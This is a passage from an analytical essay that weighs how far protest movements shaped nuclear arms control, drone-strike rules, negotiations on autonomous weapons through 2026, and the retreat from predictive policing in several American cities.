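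Gorbachev's arrival explains the timing better. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that many American officials dismissed the idea as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it. Later that year Gorbachev stopped insisting that a treaty cover British and French weapons. At the Reykjavik summit in October, he also suggested including shorter-range missiles, according to *Milestones*, a State Department history. *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (National Security Archive, 2019) shows that most of the boldest proposals of 1987 came from the Soviet side, including some for more intrusive inspections.

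Economic weakness gave Gorbachev a reason to end the arms race, which he thought was ruining the Soviet economy. That weakness doesn't explain this treaty very well, since the missiles it eliminated made up only 3 to 4% of the world's nuclear arsenals and destroying them saved little money. Reagan had his own political reasons to want an agreement by 1987, after a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had badly damaged his presidency.

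The last big obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Gorbachev had refused to sign anything unless the United States restricted it. At the end of February 1987 he dropped this condition for medium-range missiles, and notes of the Politburo meeting record him calling the move "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". The remark is the best documentary evidence that protest mattered in Moscow, although Gorbachev may have been thinking more about winning over Western opinion than about obeying it. By early 1987 Soviet experts had concluded that the shield would not work in the foreseeable future, so he gave up less by dropping the condition than he would have earlier.

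Scientists had helped to make that argument. In the early 1980s the Federation of American Scientists and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences approached Soviet colleagues directly about a test ban. In 1986 a private American group set up seismometers near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk to show that outsiders could monitor a ban. At a forum in Moscow in February 1987, Western physicists and the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov argued for separating the missile treaty from the dispute over the shield, two weeks before Gorbachev did so. Reed (2024), in *Seismic Impact*, credits such contacts with influencing Gorbachev's advisers and cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who has traced them in detail. Evangelista argues that outsiders struggled to gain access to the centralised Soviet state, but that policy could change quickly once they had persuaded its leader.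 In the United States, access was easy but results were slow. These meetings were private persuasion rather than protest, but Soviet citizens could not yet march against their own government's missiles, and its critics had almost no other way to reach it.

NATO's missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain, and Gorbachev's leadership explains why the two sides reached a deal in 1987. Protest best explains why the agreed number of missiles was zero. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) supports a similarly limited claim, that protest helped bring American governments to the negotiating table. Harrison guesses that the freeze campaign raised the chance of the treaties that followed by only 5 to 15 percentage points. Gassert and colleagues report that historians increasingly think Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. If that is right, protesters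 did less to change his mind, but they still made it harder for his advisers and allies to hold him back.

Public opinion had a more direct effect on one late concession. The Soviet Union demanded that West Germany also give up its 72 older Pershing IA missiles, though the talks had never covered them. Kohl gave way in 1987, despite opposition from conservatives in his coalition. The marches had dwindled by then, but he did not want a repeat of the protests of autumn 1983. Gassert (2020), in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, concludes that the movement had lost the fight over deployment but turned the German public further towards peace.

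On the outcome scale, the European protests rate as no change in 1983 and cancellation in 1987. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from aircraft or ships, and it let both countries keep the warheads. In 1990 the United States was preparing to reuse Pershing II warheads in a new bomb. From 2014 the American government publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and it withdrew on 2 August 2019, ending the ban after 31 years.

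In a 2025 book comparing the freeze with the movements against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, Cortright argues that street protest and conventional politics can reinforce each other. In Cortright's account of Iraq, more than ten million people demonstrated on 15 February 2003 without stopping the invasion. Opponents of the war then helped Democrats to win Congress in 2006 and Barack Obama to win the presidency in 2008, and the last American troops left in 2011. The sociologists Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas argue that the same elections led the movement to collapse, because supporters stopped protesting once their party was winning. Obama was also following a withdrawal timetable that the Bush administration had agreed with Iraq. Cortright campaigned in all three movements and so has an interest in their success. Other activists can be harder to convince that protest worked. When Cortright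 met German Greens soon after the INF Treaty, they were glum because they had failed to stop the missiles in 1983.

### New Zealand's nuclear-free law

New Zealand had no nuclear weapons, but American warships that might carry them visited its ports. From the mid-1970s, protesters in small boats met the ships in Auckland harbour. Peace groups also persuaded local councils to declare nuclear-free zones, which covered more than half the population by 1984. In June 1984 Marilyn Waring, a member of the governing National Party, withdrew her support from the government over the issue. The prime minister, Robert Muldoon, had a tiny majority and called an early election. The Labour Party, which had promised to keep nuclear ships out, won the election.

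In early 1985 New Zealand's new prime minister, David Lange, refused entry to the USS Buchanan, a destroyer. The United States would neither confirm nor deny that any of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so Lange could not rule out that the Buchanan did. The United States then reduced military and intelligence cooperation, and in August 1986 it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the two countries' defence treaty with Australia. New Zealand's parliament put the ban into law in June 1987. Under the law, the prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons, and nuclear-powered ships may not enter.

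Protest is easier to credit for New Zealand's nuclear ban than for the outcomes of most of the missile disputes. The ban saved no money, no general had asked for it, and the country lost its main military guarantee as a result. The strongest rival explanation is nationalism. France was testing nuclear weapons in the South Pacific, and in July 1985 its agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland, killing a photographer. The bombing strengthened support for the ban, but it came five months after Prime Minister David Lange had turned away the American warship Buchanan. Lange's government was also cutting subsidies and deregulating the economy, which angered many Labour supporters, and the nuclear policy helped to keep them loyal.

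Protesters also had a relatively simple task, because a majority in New Zealand's single-chamber parliament could stop the visits without anyone else's consent. The National Party accepted the ban in 1990, and it is still in force after nearly four decades. When an American warship next visited, in 2016, it complied with the ban. But the ban did not remove any weapons from the American arsenal, because the navy used other ports.

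### Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, most of them underground after the 1963 treaty. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from two underground tests. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the new Soviet parliament, called a public meeting on television, and thousands of people came. They named their movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet test sites. Protesters had been trespassing at the Nevada site for years, and police there made more than 13,000 arrests between 1985 and 1988.

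The Kazakh movement held rallies and gathered signatures, and striking coal miners took up its demand. Harrison reports that the authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989. The last test took place that October, and Nursultan Nazarbayev, the president of Kazakhstan, closed the site on 29 August 1991.

The collapse of the Soviet Union, the obvious rival explanation to protest, accounts for how Nazarbayev was able to close the site but not for the end of testing there. He acted eight days after a coup in Moscow had failed, when the central government could no longer overrule a republic, but the tests had stopped almost two years earlier, while Moscow still controlled the site. Gorbachev's reforms did make the movement possible, and he had halted Soviet testing once before, from August 1985 to early 1987. But he had then let it resume, and the armed forces still wanted to test.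 In October 1990 they exploded one more device, at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, so protest at Semipalatinsk had at first only moved the testing elsewhere. Nazarbayev credited the movement with closing the site, though by then it was popular and he had something to gain from praising it.

Kazakhstan also inherited a large nuclear arsenal and had given it up by 1995. American money and diplomacy mattered more in that decision, and Harrison attributes only 5 to 15 percentage points to protest. People who opposed tests that contaminated their own land did not necessarily oppose owning a deterrent against Russia.

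Events in the Soviet Union then helped American campaigners. After the weak freeze resolution of 1983, they had concentrated on testing, which Congress could stop by withholding money. The House voted 234 to 155 in 1986 to cut off funds for all but the smallest tests, but the Senate would not agree. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another moratorium, which weakened the argument that the United States had to keep testing because its rival did. That autumn Mike Kopetski, a congressman from Oregon, introduced a bill for an American moratorium. He had joined protests at the Nevada site and won his seat in 1990 with the help of peace activists.

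The final version stopped tests for nine months, ended them after 1996 and required negotiations for a complete ban. Cortright gives the Senate vote as 68 to 26. President Bush opposed the measure, but its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with $500 million for a particle accelerator in his home state of Texas, and he signed it on 2 October 1992. President Clinton extended the moratorium the next year. The end of the Cold War made the vote possible, but activists had kept the bill before Congress through six years of defeats. The law came closer than any other American law to what Forsberg had asked for, though it froze only testing.

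### The 2017 ban treaty

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, worked with governments that had no nuclear weapons to make the weapons illegal, since the governments that had them would not give them up. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, testing, possessing and using them. The campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty took effect in January 2021.

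More than 70 countries have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, after a citizens' petition led its parliament to insist that it take part, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. Supporters hope that the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons as disreputable as poison gas. But unlike the Geneva Protocol, which bound countries that had gas, the treaty binds only countries that had already chosen to do without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have continued to modernise their arsenals.

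## Armed drones and the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, 2009 to 2026

An armed drone can watch a person for hours and then fire a missile, while its crew sits in another country. The United States used one to kill suspected militants in Yemen in 2002 and began striking Pakistan's tribal areas in 2004. President Obama greatly expanded the Pakistani campaign from 2009. The cruise missiles of the 1980s had needed bases in countries with elected parliaments, and opponents knew years ahead where those bases would be. The president and the CIA, by contrast, decided on drone strikes in secret and without needing a vote, and the public usually learned of a strike only afterwards.

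### Protest against American strikes

In April 2009 police arrested 14 people who had walked onto Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew drones over Afghanistan. Some had earlier protested at the nearby nuclear test site. Two years later police arrested 38 people at Hancock Field, an Air National Guard base in New York State. Vigils and arrests continued at both bases for years, and a few protesters went to jail, but there is no sign that the protests interrupted the flights for long.

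Protesters in Pakistan had more to bargain with, because NATO supplied its forces in Afghanistan partly by road from Karachi. In October 2012 the opposition politician Imran Khan and about 30 American activists from the antiwar group Code Pink drove in a motorcade towards South Waziristan, one of the areas under drone attack, but the army turned them back. In November 2013 a drone strike killed the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, with whom the government had hoped to negotiate. Khan's party, which by then governed the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, blocked NATO trucks there in response. The United States suspended shipments on that route, and the blockade lasted until February 2014, when a court in Peshawar ruled it illegal.

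American drones carried out no strikes in Pakistan between late December 2013 and June 2014. The blockade may have contributed to the pause, but NATO could use another crossing further south, and American newspapers reported that the Pakistani government had asked for the pause while it tried to negotiate with the Taliban. The strikes resumed once the talks failed. Pakistan's government was an unreliable ally for the protesters, since it condemned the strikes in public but had privately agreed to some of them. It expelled the Americans from an airbase in December 2011, after American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers, but the CIA then flew its drones from Afghanistan.

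American courts would not review the strikes. In 2010 two civil liberties groups sued on behalf of the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom the government wanted to kill. A judge dismissed the case that December, and a drone killed al-Awlaki the following September. Lawsuits for documents were more successful. In 2014 an appeals court made the government publish its legal justification for killing al-Awlaki, and in 2016 another suit led it to release the text of Obama's rules on strikes.

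Counting the dead was probably the most useful work. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, compiled press reports, court papers and interviews into a public record of each strike. It counted 430 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, which killed 2,515 to 4,026 people, including 424 to 969 civilians. The ranges are wide because reporters could rarely reach the sites and witnesses disagreed about who had been a militant. In July 2016 the American government reported 64 to 116 civilian deaths from 473 strikes in several countries between 2009 and 2015. The Bureau's estimate for the same strikes was about six times as high. Without such counts, the government might not have published a figure, and outsiders would have had nothing to compare it with.

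### Rules that a president could withdraw

On 22 May 2013 Obama signed rules for strikes outside war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be unfeasible, and officials needed "near certainty" that they would not hurt civilians. The next day, Medea Benjamin of Code Pink interrupted his speech about the policy, and Obama told the audience that "the voice of that woman is worth paying attention to".

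Protest can't explain most of the fall in strikes, as the Bureau's yearly figures for Pakistan show.

| Year | US strikes in Pakistan | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54 | Obama takes office |
| 2010 | 128 | American troop numbers in Afghanistan reach about 100,000 |
| 2011 | 75 | US forces kill Osama bin Laden in Pakistan |
| 2012 | 50 | The last of Obama's extra troops leave Afghanistan |
| 2013 | 27 | Obama signs the rules in May |
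| 2014 | 25 | Pakistan's army attacks militants in North Waziristan |
| 2015 | 13 | NATO's combat mission in Afghanistan has ended |
| 2016 | 3 | Obama orders yearly reports on civilian deaths |
| 2017 | 5 | President Trump loosens the rules |
| 2018 | 1 | The administration publishes no yearly report |

Drone strikes in Pakistan had already fallen by 61% from their peak before the rules existed. Many of the strikes had protected American troops across the border in Afghanistan, and there were fewer of those troops each year. Al-Qaeda had also lost most of its leaders in the area. When Trump relaxed the rules in 2017, the strikes did not return.

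Criticism had some influence on the rules, though criticism from lawyers, allied governments and members of Congress perhaps mattered more than protests at bases. Obama had little to fear from voters, since 56% of Americans approved of the strikes in a Pew Research Center poll of February 2013. The New York Times reported in November 2012 that officials had hurried to write the rules before that month's election so that Mitt Romney, if he won, would not inherit a programme without clear limits. They would have had that motive without any protest. Protesters and investigators can more plausibly claim some credit for the order of July 2016, which required a yearly report on strikes and deaths, because they had been demanding disclosure.

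Neither measure lasted. In 2017 Trump dropped the requirement of an imminent threat and let commanders approve strikes without going to the White House. He also exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from the limits by treating them as war zones. The military carried out more than 120 strikes in Yemen that year, several times as many as in 2016. In Somalia it reported 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. In March 2019 Trump revoked the reporting duty in Obama's order.

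President Biden required White House approval for most strikes from January 2021, and in October 2022 he issued permanent rules that restored much of the 2013 policy. Strikes in Somalia fell to fewer than 20 a year, but the need for strikes had also fallen because Trump withdrew most American troops from the country just before leaving office. In early 2025 the second Trump administration lifted Biden's limits. The military carried out more than 100 strikes in Somalia that year, a record. From September 2025 it also attacked boats that it accused of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific, killing more than 100 people by the end of the year. A Senate resolution to stop the boat attacks failed in October by 48 votes to 51.

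Each president could cancel a predecessor's rules alone because Congress had never passed them. The rules gave no outsider a right to sue, and the public didn't see the full text of the 2013 rules until three years after Obama signed them. A law is harder to remove, and Trump's 2019 order left in place a 2017 law that required the Pentagon to report each year on the civilians it killed. But that law didn't cover the CIA, whose strikes had caused most of the protest. On the outcome scale, the campaign against American strikes counts at most as a partial cause of a restriction that two administrations tightened and two loosened.

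### Germany

German opponents had a better chance, because their parliament controls military spending in detail and the government depended on a party divided over armed drones. In 2012 Thomas de Maizière, the conservative defence minister, argued publicly for buying them. Peace groups campaigned against the purchase, church bodies raised ethical objections, and most Germans disapproved of American drone strikes, according to a Pew survey that year. In 2013 the conservatives formed a government with the Social Democrats, and the two parties agreed to examine the legal and ethical questions before any purchase.

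The examination lasted most of a decade. In June 2017, shortly before an election, the Social Democrats refused to approve a lease from Israel of Heron TP drones, which could carry missiles. They accepted the lease a year later on condition that the drones stayed unarmed until parliament had debated arming them. The defence ministry held public discussions in 2020 and expected approval by the end of the year. Many soldiers and the Social Democrats' own defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, wanted the weapons. But that December the party's co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said there had not been enough debate and warned of a very thin line between defending soldiers and killing by joystick. The party withheld its consent, and Felgentreu resigned as spokesman.

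There had been no marches on the scale of 1983. Opponents won the delay inside the Social Democratic Party, whose members had elected a more left-wing leadership in 2019. They needed only that party because its coalition partners would not outvote it. With an election nine months away, public unease gave the party's leaders a reason to say no. A rival explanation is that the delay did Germany little harm, since its troops in Afghanistan and Mali could often call on allies for air support. This helps explain why the conservatives tolerated the delay, but money and military need do not explain why the Social Democrats blocked a purchase that the armed forces had requested. Protest and the public opinion behind it probably account for several of the ten years of delay.

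On 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the German parliament's budget committee approved the purchase of 140 missiles for the Heron drones. The decision in principle predated the invasion. In June 2021 a conference of the Greens, long the party closest to the peace movement, had voted by 347 to 343 not to rule out armed drones. In November 2021 the Social Democrats, who had held the veto, agreed with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats to allow them, subject to binding conditions and a rejection of extralegal killing. By then the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan had shown what armed drones could do to an army without good air defences. The invasion made the purchase quicker and removed most of the remaining opposition.

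Germany has since gone much further. In 2025 its armed forces began trials of drones that fly into their targets and explode, and early in 2026 the budget committee approved large purchases from two German firms, Helsing and Stark. Opponents of the American strikes have also lost in court. Yemenis whose relatives had died in a strike sued to make Germany stop the United States from relaying drone signals through its base at Ramstein, where thousands of people had demonstrated. They won a partial victory in 2019, but a higher court reversed it in 2020, and the Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025. Overall, Germany delayed armed drones by about ten years and set conditions on their use, which its governments have so far had little occasion to test.

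### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The German coalition of 2021 also rejected weapons entirely beyond human control. A pilot aims an ordinary armed drone remotely, whereas an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target without human intervention. A group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013 to seek a ban on autonomous weapons before armies came to rely on them. By 2023 it had more than 250 member organisations from 70 countries, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). They included a German pacifist society. The campaign also found allies among technology workers, some of whom opposed Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage.

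Several of the founders had worked on the campaign against landmines, which provided the model. In 1996, governments meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering, agreed to only modest limits on mines. Canada then invited any willing government to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The CCW had also set a more encouraging precedent in 1995, when its members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely.

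Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014 and later gave the work to a group of governmental experts. The group's mandate, repeated by the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025), required it to "adopt its report by consensus", so any member could block the report. The group produced 11 guiding principles but no rules. When its talks failed in 2021, several governments said in a joint statement, published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2021), that the result had "disappointed us deeply".

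Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new law, and Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026. Weeks later, the Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on the subject, with 164 countries in favour. A year later it passed another by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that the full Assembly then approved the text by 166 to 3.

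That resolution led to talks in New York open to every country, including those outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots welcomed a forum in which no government could abuse the consensus rule. But the talks were informal, and Assembly resolutions do not oblige anyone to give up a weapon. Support had been so broad from the beginning that it could hardly grow. Committee support was 156 votes in 2025 and 163 in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Opposition in the full Assembly rose from three votes to six in 2025, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five countries that voted against a related resolution on military AI that year, according to the United Nations.

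### The talks of 2026

The CCW remained the only forum where all the main military powers took part in formal talks, and it moved slowly. Its annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025). In March 2026 the Dutch chair of the expert group admitted that governments would miss Guterres's deadline. ThePrint reported that the draft then under discussion called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". This wording leaves much to each army's interpretation, because a commander might claim to exercise judgment by choosing an area and a time and letting the machine choose the targets.

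On 4 September the group adopted a report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as defining the weapons and as a first step towards possible treaty talks. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Lex International, a foundation in Geneva, said that India and Israel also opposed negotiations, and that Brazil, Ireland and Norway were leading the effort to start them.

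The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, and seven governments, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for it. They failed because the conference decides by consensus, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough and raised objections about procedure.

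Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the week in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates never formally adopted an agenda and met informally throughout. After a night of bargaining, they told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The text omitted the word "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Governments will decide only at the end whether the instrument should be binding.

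The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". It is the first time the CCW's members have agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, after failing to do so in 2021. But the same governments can still block the result in 2028, and the decision does not stop them from buying or using autonomous weapons in the meantime. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC 2026).

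The campaign put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda and kept them there for 13 years. There is much less evidence that it changed what armies do. The Pentagon began requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force in November 2012, five months before the campaign's public launch, and its policy allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. The result so far is "no change" on the outcome scale. However, the case is a poor test of mass protest, because the campaign has worked mainly through diplomats, experts and petitions and has never drawn crowds like those of the 1980s.

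The CCW produced no treaty because its consensus rule let objecting states block one. There are two possible explanations for why the strongest military powers object. *Fighting in the Future Tense* (Sherman, 2022) argues that two sets of norms conflict, because diplomats increasingly regard autonomous weapons as unacceptable while defence officials work in a culture with its own expectations about future war and the need to prepare for it. A simpler explanation is that the weapons look useful. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation", and because defenders often jam the link between a drone and its pilot, armies have a reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. These explanations are compatible, and either would make moral pressure from abroad less effective in Washington than it was in The Hague or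 Berlin.

Governments could give up landmines more easily than autonomous weapons. Landmines were old and cheap, many generals thought they had limited value, and campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs to mines. The victims of autonomous weapons are harder to identify, because a survivor cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Even the landmine ban has weakened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently withdrawn from it because they fear a Russian attack.

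Supporters of a treaty could still negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and, in the Oslo Process of 2007 and 2008, for cluster bombs. Rauf says the governments most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to do this, depending on what the next two years of talks produce. That would avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, as they did with the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. Some of the potential members still have something to give up. Stop Killer Robots says several governments that backed a Brazilian statement in favour of moving to negotiations have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

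## Predictive policing, 2010 to 2026

From about 2010, American police departments adopted predictive policing programs, which forecast crime from past records. By the end of 2020, several of the earliest adopters had given them up. Opponents of police software usually had to persuade only a mayor, a city council or a police chief, while campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons had to win over governments that could each block it.

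Some predictive policing programs forecast where crime will happen. The best known, PredPol, analysed years of crime records by type, location, date and time. It then marked boxes on a map, about 500 feet on each side, where a crime was most likely in the next 12 hours. Officers were supposed to patrol these boxes between calls. Other programs rank named people by their risk of committing a violent crime or becoming the victim of one. Police can then watch, visit or write to those ranked highest.

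Critics objected that such forecasts can lead police to make the arrests that seem to confirm them. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, and each patrol makes five drug arrests a month wherever it goes. The police start with six patrols in the first neighbourhood and four in the second, so they make 30 arrests a month in the first and 20 in the second. If they assign patrols in proportion to arrests, the split stays at six to four, and the arrest figures seem to justify it. If the software instead moves one patrol a month to the neighbourhood with more arrests, all ten will be in the first neighbourhood after four moves. The police will then make 50 arrests a month there and none in the second, although both still have the same amount of dealing.

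This feedback is strongest for offences that the police discover themselves. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said in KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* that the company never used arrest data and forecast only crimes with a clear victim, such as car theft. People may report a stolen car whether or not a patrol is nearby, so the objection applies less to PredPol. But victims' reports can also be skewed. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites federal figures showing that only 41% of violent crime victims told the police, and that white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims.

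### Los Angeles

Los Angeles used both kinds of forecast. Its LASER programme, which began in one police district in 2011, directed patrols to areas with a lot of gun crime and kept lists of "chronic offenders". *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, describes the scoring. A person originally got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a handgun arrest and a record of violent crime. Every "quality police contact", usually a recorded stop connected with a gun, added another point. Each district was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers for officers to seek out, so a stop could raise a person's score and lead to more stops.

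The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a group based in the Skid Row neighbourhood, led the opposition. In *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, it describes its aim as "abolition of the police state", but it used more conventional methods, such as requesting police records and suing the city for more. In May 2018 it published a critical report on predictive policing and asked the inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*.

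On 24 July 2018 the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, held a special meeting on these programmes and on licence-plate readers. The coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave presentations. Courthouse News reported that privacy advocates crowded a hearing that summer and demanded a thorough review. The commissioners ordered a review on 14 August, and the department suspended the chronic offender list the same month. The suspension is the best evidence that the campaign mattered, because it came seven months before the inspector general published any findings.

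The database held 637 people, of whom 112 had no points at all, apparently because some districts had chosen people on officers' recommendations. Among those with detailed scores, 44% had been arrested for a violent crime once or never. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% in the LASER zones and by 4% outside them. Up to a third of the police time recorded in the zones seems to have come from cars parked at police buildings.

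In April 2019, protesters repeatedly disrupted the commission's meeting on the audit. The police chief, Michel Moore, ended LASER that month and told commissioners that the department would not use programmes that failed to produce results, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*. One commissioner, Shane Murphy Goldsmith, told Government Technology that the programmes had "eroded public trust" and said she appreciated the residents who had raised concerns. Moore's reason is hard to separate from Goldsmith's, because the department had run LASER for more than seven years without a thorough evaluation before the coalition pressed for one.

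The reasons for dropping PredPol are less clear. In October 2019 the coalition organised a letter from 450 academics who rejected the thinking behind PredPol's algorithm. The following April, Moore ended its use at once, citing the city's financial crisis in the pandemic and a freeze on new contracts. The company had supplied the software free in 2019, but The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* quotes Moore as saying that it was now projected to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hamid Khan, a coalition organiser, told BuzzFeed News that the decision was "clearly the community rising up". The law professor Andrew Ferguson told KQED that, with enough public pressure, "it was an easy decision to just pull the plug". The pandemic probably explains the date, but the audit and two years of criticism had left PredPol with few defenders, which probably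 made it easier to cut when the department needed savings.

The department kept using data to direct its officers. While LASER was ending, the department was already planning a "precision policing" approach that would combine crime analysis with neighbourhood engagement, and in 2020 it introduced a strategy called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. Inverse's *LAPD’s new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways* reported in 2021 that the replacement plans largely shared the old programmes' flaws. The article relied on the coalition's research, so it isn't an independent assessment, but it shows that the protesters did not think they had won. On the outcome scale, they contributed to two cancellations, followed by at least partial substitution.

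### Chicago's list

In 2012, Chicago used $3.8 million in federal grants to begin scoring people on a Strategic Subject List, often called the "heat list", which was meant to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. The first version based a person's risk on how many people arrested with them had later been killed, and how many homicide victims were one step further away in the same network of co-arrests.

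Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this version for the research organisation RAND. The police had put 426 people on the list in March 2013 but had left off others with similar scores. The researchers weighted a pool of 17,754 people who had been left off to resemble those on the list in age, arrests, police contact and other characteristics. They then adjusted for the remaining differences. The weighted group was equivalent to a sample of 273.

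Over the next year, people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but only nine were arrested, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The police told the researchers that officers checked the list for suspects after shootings, which may explain the arrests. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year had been on the list. Homicides fell after the police introduced the list, but the researchers found similar falls when they tested false starting dates in the preceding months.

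These results do not show that a better list would have failed. District commanders had almost no instructions on how to use the names, and most officers just made more contact with the people on the list. The list's designers later reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. When RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the police said they were already using the fifth.

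The department kept scoring people for three more years. By July 2018 the list covered 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, got a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. They retired the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant ended. They had made no plan to pay for it themselves and had never obtained the algorithm from the university that built it.

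The end of the grant therefore explains the timing better than protest or RAND's findings. The ACLU of Illinois cited both "years of public criticism" and the evaluation when it argued that the police should never have used the databases. That criticism may have made the department less willing to find new money, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The police also said they might develop similar programmes in future.

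### Santa Cruz and New Orleans

Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol had its headquarters, began using predictive policing in 2011. On 23 June 2020, a month after the killing of George Floyd, its council voted unanimously to ban both predictive policing and facial recognition. Nearly 400 residents had signed an ACLU petition for the ban. But Andy Mills had already ended the department's use of the software when he became police chief in 2017, because he thought it put officers in conflict with residents. The ban didn't take away any technology the police were using, and even PredPol supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020).

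The ban, which an ACLU lawyer called "ironclad", has an exception. Under the *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020), the council can approve a system by resolution if it finds that the technology has the support of peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. MacDonald said PredPol was confident that its software met these conditions. The ordinance still makes a return harder than it was under Mills's moratorium, which a later chief could have ended alone. It also lets residents sue over violations that the city does not correct. In January 2021, Oakland added a ban to its surveillance oversight ordinance, which requires public notice and a council vote on such technology.

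The data company Palantir had given New Orleans its software free since 2012, as a charitable arrangement with the mayor's anti-violence programme, and key council members did not know about it. In late February 2018, Type Investigations (2018) and the technology site The Verge exposed the arrangement. Two weeks later the mayor, Mitch Landrieu, said he would not renew it. The ACLU had criticised the programme, but there had been no time for a mass campaign. The arrangement might have lapsed anyway, because the latest extension had been due to expire on 21 February and Landrieu was about to leave office. But the city had renewed it three times while it was secret, so publicity is the more likely reason it ended.

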